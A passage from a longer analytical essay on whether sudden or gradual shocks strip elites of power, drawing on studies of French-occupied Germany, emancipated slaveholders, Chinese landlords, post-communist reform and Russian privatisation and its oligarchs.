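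*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) compared German territories by how many years they had spent under French control. It covered fewer than twenty territories and measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns. The occupied territories had not been growing faster than the others before 1800, but they pulled ahead after 1850. Nineteen years of French rule, the length of the Rhineland's occupation, was associated with an urban share roughly nine percentage points higher by 1900.

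The reforms can be credited with this growth only if the French did not pick places that were going to prosper anyway. They wanted the Rhine as a military frontier, which suggests they did not choose for economic promise, but western Germany also had the coal that later industry needed. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French Revolution and German industrialization*, argue that coal explains the growth and that the original study misdates several reforms. With so few territories to compare, statistics alone are unlikely to settle the dispute.

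Urban growth is also an indirect measure of power. It suggests that guilds and nobles could no longer keep competitors out, but many nobles kept their land. How long they went without their privileges depended on who governed next. The Rhineland and Hesse-Kassel both went through abrupt reform, but only the Rhineland had a later government that upheld it. Prussia took over most of the Rhineland in 1815 and, after lobbying by local lawyers and merchants, kept French civil law there until 1900. The ruler of Hesse-Kassel returned from exile in 1813 and set about restoring the old order.

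### Slaveholders after the American Civil War

In the American South, emancipation took away a large part of the elite's wealth within a few years and without compensation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in slaves. A planter who owned many slaves and little land lost much more than an equally rich neighbour who owned mostly land.

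Households that had owned more slaves were still substantially poorer in 1870. By 1900 their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of other rich families, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely. In an earlier version of the paper, Ager and colleagues reported that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in schooling and occupation.

The comparison assumes that the two kinds of household were otherwise alike. Large slaveholders may have had better connections before the war than other families of the same wealth, which would explain part of their recovery. Catching up also does not mean that the white elite as a whole regained its former wealth. The South stayed poor for generations, so a family could match its neighbours while both lagged behind the North. Former slaveholders also permanently lost the power to own, sell or bequeath other people.

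Slavery is one of the few institutions that governments have ended at different speeds. New York's 1799 law freed only children born after that July, and only once they had worked for their mother's owner until the age of 25 or 28. *Philanthropy at Bargain Prices* (Fogel and Engerman, 1974) calculates that slaves bore most of the cost of emancipation under such laws, because their unpaid work compensated the owners. Some owners also sold slaves to the South before the law could free them. Gradual emancipation clearly protected owners' wealth. Southern planters had no such protection, but their families had recovered from the loss within two generations.

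### Landlords' grandchildren in China

The Chinese Communists went further than the Union government had. Around 1950 they redistributed more than 40 per cent of the country's farmland and gave every rural family a class label. People with landlord ancestors faced discrimination for decades, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 the state largely closed off schools and universities as a route to advancement.

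*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) follows these families through land-reform archives, censuses and a modern household survey. The parents' generation, which grew up under Mao, had lost its advantage. But the grandchildren of landlords and rich peasants earned about 16 per cent more than other people in the same area and had about 11 per cent more schooling.

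This is remarkable persistence, but the revolution reached all of mainland China, so the study can't compare these families with landlords who were spared, as an ideal natural experiment would. Without the revolution, the grandchildren might have been several times richer than their neighbours, in which case their 16 per cent advantage is what remained after an enormous loss. The survey also includes only families with living descendants in mainland China, so it misses landlords who died childless in the violence or fled to Taiwan and Hong Kong.

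China had seen something similar three centuries before, when the Ming dynasty collapsed amid rebellion and invasion. In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) found that the regions with the most destruction suffered lasting damage, but that elite families persisted despite the change of regime. Anyone studying only regions would have wrongly concluded that the old elite was ruined. Families who had lived through more destruction put more emphasis on preparing their sons for the civil service examinations.

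### What the families still had

In each of these cases, the family lost property but kept what was harder to confiscate. Ager and colleagues found that sons of slaveholders married into other former slaveholding families, which gave them access to whatever land, credit and contacts those families still had. They found less evidence that fathers had passed on business skills. In China, Alesina and colleagues point to kinship networks that outlasted the revolutions and to values taught at home. Landlords' grandchildren were less troubled by inequality and more inclined to think that effort is rewarded. Attitudes can result from success as well as cause it, so the evidence on values is weaker than the evidence on schooling.

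A lottery gives some idea of how much money contributes on its own. In 1832 Georgia held a lottery to give away land taken from the Cherokee, and almost every white man could enter. Bleakley and Ferrie (2016), in *Shocking Behavior*, traced winners and losers through later censuses. A winning ticket was worth about as much as a typical family owned, but the winners' sons grew up no richer and no better schooled than the losers' sons. This makes it less surprising that the effect of losing wealth can also disappear within a generation.

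Elites still need a route back to power to recover from a shock. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, the civil service examinations were that route, and they continued through the change of dynasty. In 1905 the Qing government abruptly abolished them. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) found that prefectures with more examination places per head then produced more revolutionaries and were more likely to rise up in 1911. Ambitious families there had lost their best chance of advancement, which gave them a reason to want a different government.

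The family studies may not apply to technology, because land reform and emancipation took elites' assets but left the value of their literacy, contacts and good manners intact. A technology that made an elite's education worthless would damage its means of recovery, and none of these studies measures how families cope with that.

### Scheidel's four levellers

The historian Walter Scheidel draws a much bleaker lesson from some of the same events. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he argues that since the Stone Age only four kinds of violent shock have greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, and deadly pandemics. In Japan, one of his strongest cases, the richest 1 per cent's share of income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing. The American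 occupation then redistributed farmland, taxed large fortunes heavily and broke up the family-owned business groups.

Scheidel's thesis is about how concentrated wealth is, while the studies of slaveholders and landlords are about which families hold it, so they do not contradict each other. Wealth can be spread more evenly for decades while the same families stay near the top. Scheidel also accepts that inequality usually returns once the violence ends.

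The economic historian Guido Alfani has found a case that fits poorly with the thesis that rapid shocks redistribute more power than gradual ones. Italian property-tax records suggest that after the Black Death the richest tenth of the population lost 15 to 20 per cent of all wealth. Fathers had divided their estates among several heirs, many of whom had more property than they could use, and workers with higher wages could buy some of it. In 1630 another plague, just as fast and almost as violent, killed perhaps a third of the people of northern Italy, but inequality hardly fell. By then, rich families had adopted legal arrangements that kept an estate whole from one generation to the next.

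Other critics doubt that violence was necessary to reduce inequality in the twentieth century. The richest 1 per cent of Britons owned about 70 per cent of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20 per cent in the early 1980s, and much of that fall came in peacetime. *Richer and More Equal* (Waldenström 2024) argues that wealth in western countries became more equal mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, rather than because the rich were ruined. Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, followed a similar path. Scheidel can reply that the wars made high taxes and welfare states politically possible even in neutral countries. That may be true, but it counts decades of peaceful legislation as part of a "violent shock", which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis.

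### When the loss lasted

None of these elites permanently lost power just because it suddenly lost wealth. The slaveholders' families recovered within two generations, and the Chinese landlords' families regained at least part of their advantage. British peers lost their veto even though they kept most of their fortunes through a slow shock. Five episodes are too few to estimate a rate, particularly since scholars study them because they were dramatic, but they suggest that families recover lost wealth more easily than lost legal privileges.

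Elites' lasting losses were mostly of specific powers, such as holding tenants as serfs, excluding competitors from a trade, owning people or vetoing a budget. In each case someone had the means to prevent the power's return and a continuing interest in doing so. English lords competed for one another's workers as long as workers were scarce, and Prussian courts kept applying the French code. In the American South, the constitutional ban on slavery survived the withdrawal of federal troops, but black men lost the vote in practice because the federal government declined for decades to enforce their right to it.

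## Country comparisons: fast, partial and slow reform after communism

Communist officials had broader power than any landlord, because they decided what nearly every factory made, what it charged and who ran it. After the Soviet bloc collapsed between 1989 and 1991, almost thirty countries had to replace their planned economies, and they did so at very different speeds. Economists and political scientists still disagree about whether fast or slow reform left more power with insiders.

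### What governments changed

Under central planning, the state owned almost all firms, covered their losses and treated large-scale private trade as a crime. Replacing this system involved four tasks. Stabilisation meant stopping inflation, mainly by cutting subsidies and printing less money. Liberalisation meant freeing prices and foreign trade and letting people open businesses. Privatisation meant finding owners for thousands of state firms. Governments also had to build institutions that markets rely on, such as commercial courts, banking supervision and competition law.

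Some market reforms, such as freeing prices, can be made overnight, while others, such as training judges, take years. Poland freed most prices and opened up to foreign trade in January 1990 but took many years to sell its large state firms. Russia freed most prices in January 1992 but kept controls on oil and gas. It then gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Hungary had begun market reforms under communism and continued them step by step. Ukraine put off reform until 1994. Alyaksandr Lukashenko became president of Belarus that same year and began to restore an essentially Soviet economy there.

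### Why reformers were in a hurry

Advocates of shock therapy had political as well as economic reasons for speed. They thought the fall of communism had opened a short period of "extraordinary politics", after which managers and workers in state firms would organise to stop reform. *Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries* (Hamm, King and Stuckler, 2012) quotes Ira Lieberman, a World Bank official, who recalled that Russian reformers feared the communists' return and wanted to create "facts on the ground". Advocates also expected new owners to demand courts and property law once they had something to protect.

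Gradualists replied that privatisation without working courts would encourage owners to strip their firms of assets instead of investing in them. Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, became the best known of these critics.

The economist Gérard Roland surveyed the political side of the argument in *The Political Economy of Transition* (2002). He distinguished the problem of getting a reform accepted from the problem of keeping it in place, and speed affects the two differently. Suppose that a full reform is equally likely to bring a country a gain of 10 or a loss of 14. Its expected value is −2, so voters would reject it. Now suppose that the government can start with a small part of the reform, which costs 1 and reveals whether the rest will work. Cancelling it costs another 1. The expected value is then

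½ × (10 − 1) + ½ × (−1 − 1) = 3.5

and voters would agree to try. But the option to cancel also gives opponents a second chance. If undoing the full reform would cost 15, voters would keep it even after a loss of 14. A government that is confident of its programme and has a free hand for only a year therefore has good reason to do everything at once.

### The winners who stopped halfway

Voters threw out reforming governments in countries such as Poland, Hungary and Lithuania, but the new governments mostly kept the reforms. On a World Bank index of liberalisation that runs from 0 to 1, the only reversals up to 1994 were falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in parts of the Bulgarian and Slovak scores. In the early 1990s most political scientists had expected the losers from reform to be the main threat to it. They thought output and jobs would fall before they recovered, a pattern known as the J-curve,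 and that angry voters would bring back the old system.

In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) argued that the main obstruction to reform came from people who were already doing well. When a government frees some markets and not others, anyone who can buy in a controlled market and sell in a free one can profit easily. Managers of state enterprises bought oil and gas at subsidised domestic prices and sold them abroad at world prices. Others borrowed from the state at low rates, supposedly to keep production going, and lent the money at high rates. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions and shared in the monopoly profits.

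People who profited from partial reform wanted neither a return to central planning nor a full market economy. Suppose an exporter buys a million barrels of oil a year at $2 each and sells them at $20, for a profit of $18 million. Freeing the domestic oil price would end this profit but raise national income by $100 million, of which the exporter would receive 1 per cent. The exporter would lose $17 million a year overall and would pay almost that much to stop the reform. Everyone else would gain far more in total, but the gain would be divided among so many people that few would campaign for it. Hellman called the result, in which the winners from early reforms block further ones, a partial reform equilibrium.

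Even a comprehensive programme opens such gaps for a while, since its parts take different lengths of time. The early winners may become rich enough to keep the gaps open. In this account, insiders gain power when reforms move at unequal speeds, so a very fast change in one area can strengthen them if other areas lag behind.

As a remedy, Hellman proposed giving the losers more political influence, whereas many economists had advised shielding reforming governments from voters. Yet the countries that went furthest with reform had frequent changes of government and broad coalitions, while presidents with secure tenure reformed little. Across the region, political rights and economic reform had a correlation of 0.78.

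### Inequality and lost output

If partial reform enriches a few people at everyone else's expense, countries that stopped halfway should have become more unequal and lost more output than those that reformed least or most. Hellman sorted the countries that had avoided war into four groups by how far they had liberalised.

| Group | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in GDP since 1989 |
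|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers | 18% | 19.4% |
| High intermediate | 43% | 35.2% |
| Low intermediate | 53% | 43.0% |
| Slow reformers | 30% | 28.3% |

The region's average Gini coefficient rose from 24 to 32 in about six years, which was almost unprecedented since the Second World War. Russia's Gini coefficient doubled, and the income share of its richest fifth rose by 20 percentage points. In the advanced group, that share rose by only 2.8 points on average.

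Hellman also measured how uneven each country's reforms were, using the variance of its European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) ratings, which run from 1 to 4, in nine areas such as trade, banking and law. A country rated 3 in every area has a variance of zero. A country with four ratings of 4, four of 2 and one of 3 has the same average but a variance of 0.89. The two intermediate groups had the most uneven reforms and the largest rises in inequality.

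The pattern fits the theory, but Hellman warned that it "cannot support any causal claims". Only five countries were advanced reformers (Poland, Hungary, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia), and all were close to western markets. Many of the others had belonged to the Soviet Union and lost their main customers and suppliers when it broke up. The groups also reflect how far reform had gone by the mid-1990s, not how fast. Estonia, which many economists count among the fastest reformers, was in the high intermediate group.

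A rise in inequality also does not show who gained. Hellman considered tracking how many former communist officials still held important posts, but this would have missed the new bankers and traders who had also profited from partial reform. The inequality figures therefore provide evidence about concentration but little about turnover.

Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested the two theories with data on 25 countries up to 1999. If the losers from reform were the main threat to it, democracies should have reformed less successfully than dictatorships, particularly when unemployment was high. For an otherwise typical country, the model predicted inflation of about 55 per cent in a democracy and over 110 per cent in a dictatorship. It predicted that income per head would be about 24 per cent below its 1987 level in a democracy and 32 per cent below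 in a dictatorship. Higher unemployment was associated with lower inflation and smaller losses of income.

These results count against the J-curve theory, though they support the alternative less than Slantchev claimed. Inflation and growth depend on many things besides reform, and the test does not measure the winners' influence, which Slantchev thought almost impossible to quantify. High unemployment may have been a sign that reform was working, if it meant that state firms had stopped paying idle workers.

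### Which countries count as fast

The economist Oleh Havrylyshyn makes the strongest claims for rapid reform. Havrylyshyn published an early version of the argument in 2007 through the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, and updated it there with two colleagues in a longer study in 2016. They found that rapid reformers had shorter recessions, less poverty, smaller rises in inequality and less corruption. Rapid reformers also built better institutions, while no country followed the gradualists' advice to build institutions first.

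According to the Cato Institute study, reform was slow usually because the old communist rulers were still in power and wanted time to become the new capitalist class. Delay let them profit from partly freed markets until they were rich enough to control policy. The Baltic states had 0.11 billionaires per million people and Central Europe had 0.255, compared with 0.485 in the nine former Soviet republics that reformed gradually.

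The Cato Institute study includes Russia in its averages for gradual reformers. It defines a rapid reformer as a country whose score on the EBRD's index of progress towards a market economy rose by at least one point in the first three or four years, and it notes that Russia's leap between 1991 and 1994 was about as large as Poland's. But it calls Russia an "aborted big-bang" because the acting prime minister, Yegor Gaidar, soon lost office and some of the reforms were reversed. Croatia and Slovenia missed the deadline, but the study counts them as rapid reformers because they had caught up by 1995.

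The result on billionaires depends on classifying Russia as a gradual reformer. *Forbes* listed about 110 Russian billionaires in 2014, or nearly 0.8 per million people. The other eight gradual reformers had about 15 among some 95 million people, or roughly 0.16 per million, which is below the Central European figure. If Russia were classified as a rapid reformer, the rapid group would have more billionaires per head than the gradual one.

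Russia's reforms did lose momentum, and its controls on energy prices were the kind of gap in reform that lets insiders profit, so a separate label is reasonable. But a country that starts fast and then stalls should not count as evidence against starting slowly. If only successful reforms count as fast, speed will look good whatever its effects. The finding on institutions is less vulnerable to this problem, because countries such as Ukraine that clearly delayed reform also had serious corruption.

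Researchers on the other side classify the same countries differently.

| Country | Cato Institute | Hellman | Hamm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Rapid | Advanced | Gradual in creating a private sector |
| Slovenia | Rapid | Advanced | Gradual in creating a private sector |
| Czech Republic | Rapid | Advanced | Mass privatiser |
| Russia | Aborted big bang, averaged with gradual reformers | Low intermediate | Mass privatiser |

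Poland's success therefore supports fast reform of prices and trade but a slower sale of large firms. The Cato Institute study acknowledges that Poland and Slovenia long delayed that sale and that their economies still recovered by 1993–94.

The scores may also be biased. Hamm and colleagues cite King and Stuckler's finding that EBRD staff tended to rate countries with growing economies as better privatisers than they were. A correlation between good scores and good results would then partly reflect this bias.

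### Giving away state firms

Hamm and colleagues studied one rapid policy, mass privatisation, rather than reform as a whole. Governments handed out shares in much of industry within a few years, usually in return for vouchers that cost citizens little or nothing. The study counted a country as a mass privatiser if its programme covered at least a quarter of its large enterprises.

The theory is that such programmes weakened the state in two ways. The treasury lost the profits of state firms at once, before it had learned to tax private ones. The new shareholders were also too numerous and scattered to supervise the managers, who often stripped assets, traded by barter and stopped paying taxes. The state then couldn't pay its officials properly, which made them easier to bribe.

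From 1990 to 2000, government spending was about 20 per cent lower in mass-privatising countries than in others, after adjusting for differences such as war and oil wealth. GDP per head was at least 16 per cent lower. A survey of managers in almost 4,000 companies gave similar results. In mass-privatising countries, privatised firms with domestic owners were 78 per cent more likely than state firms to use barter, 56 per cent more likely to owe taxes and 41 per cent less likely to have invested.

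Hamm and colleagues looked for but found no evidence that weak states chose vouchers because they could not manage anything more complicated. When they adjusted for the factors that made a country likely to adopt the policy, the estimated loss of GDP rose to 42.7 per cent. The estimate deserves caution because it changes so much with the method. The effect on government spending was clear only in the former Soviet Union. The Czech Republic privatised by voucher and did fairly well, although many of the firms returned to state ownership before foreign investors bought them.

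*Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (2005) reached the opposite conclusion. It covers 23 countries from 1990 to 2003 and finds that mass privatisation raised growth, while other methods had no significant effect. It suggests that speed helped by cutting firms' ties to the state. The results may differ because this paper explains growth rates, whereas Hamm and colleagues estimate the level of income. An economy that shrinks from 100 to 60 and recovers to 75 has grown by 25 per cent since its low point. One that shrinks from 100 to 85 and recovers to 95 has grown by only 12 per cent, but its people are richer.

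Sergio Godoy and Joseph Stiglitz tried to separate the speed of privatisation from the amount privatised in *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries* (2006). A study that compares only totals after ten years would treat a country that sold 80 per cent of its firms in the first two years the same as one that reached 80 per cent by steady sales over the whole decade. Godoy and Stiglitz found that faster privatisation went with slower growth and that good legal institutions went with faster growth. Earlier studies with fewer years of data had mostly favoured fast privatisation.

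The evidence is somewhat better for freeing prices and trade quickly than for giving away large firms quickly, but it is still mixed. Hamm and colleagues found that price liberalisation lowered GDP about as much as mass privatisation did. All of these studies measure output, tax revenue or corruption more directly than they measure who held power.

### Divided parliaments

The pace of reform and who benefited from it may have depended on how divided a country's politicians were. In *Building States and Markets After Communism*, Frye measured polarisation by how far apart the head of government and the largest opposition party in parliament were on economic policy. In a polarised democracy, an election could change the whole economic system.

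People in such a country have little reason to adapt. Suppose that retraining costs a worker 10 and brings in 3 a year for as long as the current policy lasts. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the policy will end, the expected return is 3 / 0.1 = 30. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected return is only 3 / 0.5 = 6, which is less than the cost, so the worker does better to wait. Firms make the same calculation about new machinery. With little investment to tax, the government can't afford decent pensions and instead buys support from business through cheap privatisation, tax breaks and weak regulation.

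In Frye's comparison of Poland, Russia and Bulgaria, political polarisation could undermine both fast and slow reform. Poland's former communists had become social democrats who accepted the market, so businesses could expect the main reforms to survive a change of government. The Polish government liberalised quickly while building regulatory institutions and paying generous benefits. In Russia, the anticommunist president Boris Yeltsin faced a powerful opposition that wanted a very different economy. Privatisation was fast, but regulation stayed weak and benefits were low. In Bulgaria in 1995, a socialist government faced strong right-wing opposition. It reformed slowly, but it still gave firms tax breaks and neglected regulation.

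Autocracy did not solve the problem, because an unrestrained ruler may change policy or seize an investment at any time. In Uzbekistan, the old leadership stayed in charge and reform was slow and uneven.

Frye accepts much of the partial-reform theory but objects that it does not explain why politicians begin reforms at all. Measuring polarisation at the first election before reform reduces the risk of mistaking a result of reform for its cause. But polarisation was higher where incomes were more unequal, and the two are hard to separate.

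Yeltsin's reformers hurried because they feared the communists would return. The same fear gave them a reason to favour Russian businessmen who would support them, as in the later loans-for-shares auctions. Fast reform and oligarchy would then tend to occur together even if the speed of reform did not cause oligarchy.

### China's two prices

China kept the planned economy running while a market grew around it. Isabella Weber describes the policy in *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021). From the mid-1980s, a state factory had to deliver a fixed quota at the official price and could sell anything above it at the market price. Chinese leaders considered freeing most prices at once in 1986 and again in 1988. The 1988 attempt set off panic buying and high inflation, and they withdrew it.

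In a 2000 paper, Roland and two co-authors showed why this dual-track system can make reform acceptable to almost everyone. A factory that received 100 tonnes of cheap steel under the plan still receives it, so the factory loses nothing when other steel is sold at market prices. The plan also becomes less important over time without political conflict. If the quota stays at 100 tonnes while output grows by 10 per cent a year from 110 tonnes, the quota falls from 91 to 35 per cent of output in ten years.

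According to partial-reform theory, insiders who profit from having two prices for the same steel will try to block further reform. Chinese officials did buy goods at the plan price and resell them on the market, and anger at this profiteering helped to fill Tiananmen Square in 1989. But the insiders did not stop the government from closing most of the remaining price gaps in the early 1990s, and the economy grew quickly throughout. One difference from the Soviet Union was that Beijing could still enforce deliveries. In the last Soviet years, state managers diverted supplies to private buyers who offered more, and other factories ran short.

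China also had an easier starting point. About 70 per cent of its workers were in farming in 1978, compared with roughly one in seven in Russia at the end of the Soviet period. Chinese villagers could move into new businesses while the old factories stayed open. In Russia most workers already worked in state industry or services, so new firms had to hire people away from the old ones.

Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty, Li Yang and Gabriel Zucman compared the distribution of income and wealth in Russia and China in *From Communism to Capitalism* (2018). In Russia, the richest tenth's share of income rose from under 25 per cent in 1990–91 to over 45 per cent in 1996. In China, it rose from 27 per cent in 1978 to 41 per cent in 2015. The Russian increase was larger and took about five years instead of 37. The gap between the two countries is narrower for wealth.

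| Approximate share of private wealth | China, 1995 | China, 2015 | Russia, 1995 | Russia, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 41% | 67% | 53% | 71% |
| Richest 1% | 16% | 30% | 22% | 43% |

Gradual reform in China did not prevent wealth from becoming highly concentrated. Over these twenty years, the richest tenth's share of wealth rose by 26 percentage points in China and 18 in Russia. Russia stands out for the share held by its richest 1 per cent. These estimates rely partly on magazine lists of billionaires, because household surveys miss most of the very rich, so small differences mean little.

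The two countries differed far more politically. The Soviet Communist Party lost control of the state, while the Chinese party retained it and kept about 30 per cent of national wealth in public hands. Entrants grew rich in China without displacing the party, as the popular claim predicts for slow change. But the party also used the army against protesters in 1989, so its survival can't be attributed to the pace of its price reforms.

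### New laws and new machines

Economic reform is an imperfect stand-in for technological change. Reforms are easier to reverse, since a parliament can restore price controls but cannot make people forget how to build a power loom. Reformers hurried partly to make their changes irreversible, a motive that is much weaker for inventors. Privatisation also gives property to particular people, often under rules that insiders helped to write, whereas a new machine mainly changes the value of what people already own or know how to do.

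The collapse of the state is even harder to set aside. Russia lost its ruling party, its borders and much of its foreign trade around the time it changed its economic system. Few technologies have arrived in such conditions. A working government might have taxed or restrained the early winners.

The mechanism of partial reform depends less on these circumstances. It requires only that one part of the economy changes faster than another and somebody can trade between the two. A company with the only licence to use a new technology in a regulated industry is in much the same position as the Russian oil exporter, and has the same reason to oppose licences for competitors.

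## Ownership records: who gained from Russian privatisation

Ownership records can show who gained from privatisation, which inequality figures do not, because researchers have identified the owners of most large Russian firms and traced their earlier careers. The state owned almost all of Russia's industry in 1991 and had given away or sold most of it by 1997.

### Vouchers

From October 1992, almost every Russian citizen could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares in state firms. Over the next two years the government privatised most medium-sized and large firms in this way. Although the vouchers were equal, people who already worked in a firm got much better terms than other citizens. Most firms chose a scheme that let their workers and managers buy 51 per cent of the voting shares before outsiders could bid. The price was 1.7 times the firm's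 mid-1992 book value, which inflation soon made trivial.

Workers received most of these shares, but managers kept control because the new shareholders were scattered and workers depended on the director for wages. In *Small leap forward*, Borocz and Rona-Tas (1995) point out that managers also had contacts and technical knowledge that no outsider could match. Some managers used these advantages to talk down the price of their own firm and then bought it for a token sum.

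The gas monopoly Gazprom, Russia's most valuable company, shows how much insiders could gain from privatisation. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, reports that the state gave away 58.9 per cent of Gazprom's shares for vouchers. Workers got 15 per cent. The company took 10 per cent, which it later sold very cheaply to firms that belonged largely to its executives' relatives and associates. It sold the remaining 33.9 per cent at regional auctions that it ran itself. At the market price of October 1995, these shares were worth $2.5 billion in total, and managers and workers had received at least $1 billion of that.

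### Loans for shares

By 1995 privatisation had almost stopped. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, had banned the sale of state shares in oil companies. The budget relied on 8.7 trillion roubles (about $1.9 billion) from privatisation that year, but by September the government had raised only 162 billion roubles. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that the government borrow against the shares instead of selling them.

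In late 1995 the government auctioned the right to lend it money. Each winner made a loan and received a block of shares in a state company to manage in trust. If the government did not repay by September 1996, the lender could sell the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit. A bank that lent $100 million and sold the shares for $120 million would keep $6 million and pass $14 million to the state. A bank secretly selling to itself would therefore want a price barely above $100 million. The government never repaid, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

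They also kept competitors out. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day. The organisers barred one bidder over its paperwork, and the company's own pension fund won. At other auctions, disqualified bidders opened their envelopes to show offers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winning bid.

The original plan covered 43 companies, but most of the managers got their companies taken off the list. Four of the remaining 16 attracted no bids, so the state pledged stakes in 12 companies for loans of about $800 million. Treisman values the stakes at $1.5–1.9 billion, or 8 to 10 per cent of the Russian stock market at the time. They were worth less than the Gazprom shares that the state had exchanged for vouchers.

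The presidential election of June 1996 fell between the loans and the sales. Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to defeat Boris Yeltsin and cancel the scheme, so the lenders had a strong interest in Yeltsin's victory. Treisman doubts that this interest mattered much, because rich businessmen had many other reasons to fear the Communists. Vladimir Gusinsky used his television network to support Yeltsin even though he had won nothing in the auctions.

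### Who got the bargains

Some buyers were outsiders who had made their money in trade and banking, whom Russians came to call oligarchs, and others were "red directors", the companies' Soviet-era managers. Treisman compared what the state finally received for five of the largest stakes with their stock-market value in October 1995. The comparison excludes another large stake, in the oil company Sidanko, because no share price was available.

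| Company | Buyer | Size of stake | Market value | State received | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | Potanin | 38% | $264m | $230m | 13% |
| Sibneft | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | $128m | $107m | 16% |
| Yukos | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 45% | $291m | $160m | 45% |
| Surgutneftegaz | Its managers | 40% | $288m | $88m | 69% |
| LUKoil | Its managers | 5% | $383m | $41m | 89% |

The two groups of managers together saved $542 million, and the three outsiders saved $185 million. Governments elsewhere also sell state firms cheaply to make sure they find buyers. A study of ten emerging markets found an average discount of 34 per cent, so among the outsiders' purchases only Yukos looks unusually cheap.

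These figures are approximate. The buyer of the Surgutneftegaz stake also had to pay $227 million of the company's overdue taxes. If the pension fund paid this with its own money, its discount falls to about 22 per cent, even after counting the 40 per cent of the benefit it recovered as a shareholder. But LUKoil's managers alone still saved more than the three outsiders together. The outsiders' true discounts were probably larger, because they bought stakes big enough to bring control. Buyers normally pay extra for such stakes, while stock-market prices are for small parcels of shares.

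Risk also lowered the prices. Berezovsky could find no foreign partners, and the investor George Soros reportedly advised him not to bid because he expected the Communists to win the election. But this argument is weaker for the lenders, who were helping to decide the election and so could reduce a risk that other bidders had to accept.

### The case against the oligarchs

Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Globalization and Its Discontents* (2002) that the scheme's winners had stripped assets from Russia's best companies and left them close to bankruptcy. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova described the oligarchs as "crooks" who used their wealth to corrupt the government further and block reform.

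This is a fair description of the first few years, when the new owners issued extra shares to dilute other shareholders' stakes and, after the financial crisis of 1998, defaulted on loans from western banks. It fits the following years badly. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose by 62 per cent at the companies that outsiders had bought through the scheme, by 46 per cent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, and by 15 per cent at three companies still owned by the state. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) found that in 2002 productivity grew about 8 percentage points faster in oligarchs' firms than in those of other private Russian owners, but found no such advantage in earlier years. The oligarchs may also have picked firms with more room to improve.

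Good management doesn't settle who should have had the gains. In 2003, 45 per cent of Yukos had a market value of almost $15 billion, about 90 times what the state had received for it. Treisman correctly replies that anyone who put $150 million into a broad selection of Russian shares in November 1995 would also have been a billionaire by 2008, but very few Russians had that much to invest in 1995.

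The loans-for-shares auctions account for only a small part of Russia's great fortunes. Of the 87 Russians on the *Forbes* list of billionaires in 2008, only eight had any connection with them. Vagit Alekperov, a former acting Soviet oil minister, assembled LUKoil from some of the country's best oil fields and then became its president. By 1996 its managers and employees owned at least 36 per cent of the company, and only about a seventh of that stake had come through the auctions.

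### How much the oligarchs owned

Russian firms often belonged to other firms, which belonged to partnerships registered abroad. Guriev and Rachinsky used a World Bank survey that traced such chains in 2003 for about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors. They identified 627 final owners, including governments and foreign companies. If a group owned 60 per cent of a firm, they credited it with 60 per cent of the firm's sales and workers. This understates the group's power, since a 60 per cent owner can usually make all the decisions.

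Even so, the 22 largest private groups accounted for 39 per cent of the sample's sales and 42 per cent of its jobs. The federal government had 26 per cent of sales. The groups dominated raw materials, with 72 per cent of sales in oil, 80 per cent in aluminium and 92 per cent in other non-ferrous metals. They had only 12 per cent in machinery and almost nothing in gas, where Gazprom was still a state company. The sample consisted of the largest firms in the largest sectors, so the groups' share of the whole economy was probably smaller.

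The ten largest groups or families owned 60 per cent of the Russian stock market, more than in any other country with comparable figures. The share was 58 per cent in Indonesia before its 1997 crisis, including the holdings of President Suharto's family, and below 35 per cent throughout continental Europe.

Few of these groups had a monopoly, however. Several oligarchs competed in oil, so the sum of squared market shares there was only 0.13, compared with 0.87 in gas. Most of their other large industries sold on world markets, where no Russian firm could set the price.

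### Insiders and outsiders

Guriev and Rachinsky describe two routes to ownership. Older oligarchs had usually managed Soviet enterprises or supervised them from a ministry, and privatisation turned their de facto control into legal ownership. Younger ones had made money in the late 1980s from the gaps that partial reform had opened between state and market prices. When privatisation began, they were among the few Russians with cash. Some built businesses without the loans-for-shares scheme. In 1992 three entrepreneurs borrowed $50,000 and leased a production line in a Moscow dairy to make juice. Ten years later they listed their company, Wimm-Bill-Dann, on the New York Stock Exchange.

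In *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, Braguinsky (2009) followed a much larger group, the 296 leading tycoons of the second half of the 1990s. He classed 132 of them as insiders, meaning that they had run the same business before the end of 1991, had held a senior Soviet post, or were relatives or long-standing colleagues of people who had. These insiders came from the *nomenklatura*, the officials and managers whose appointments needed the Communist Party's approval. The *nomenklatura* and their families made up 1 to 3 per cent of the Soviet population.

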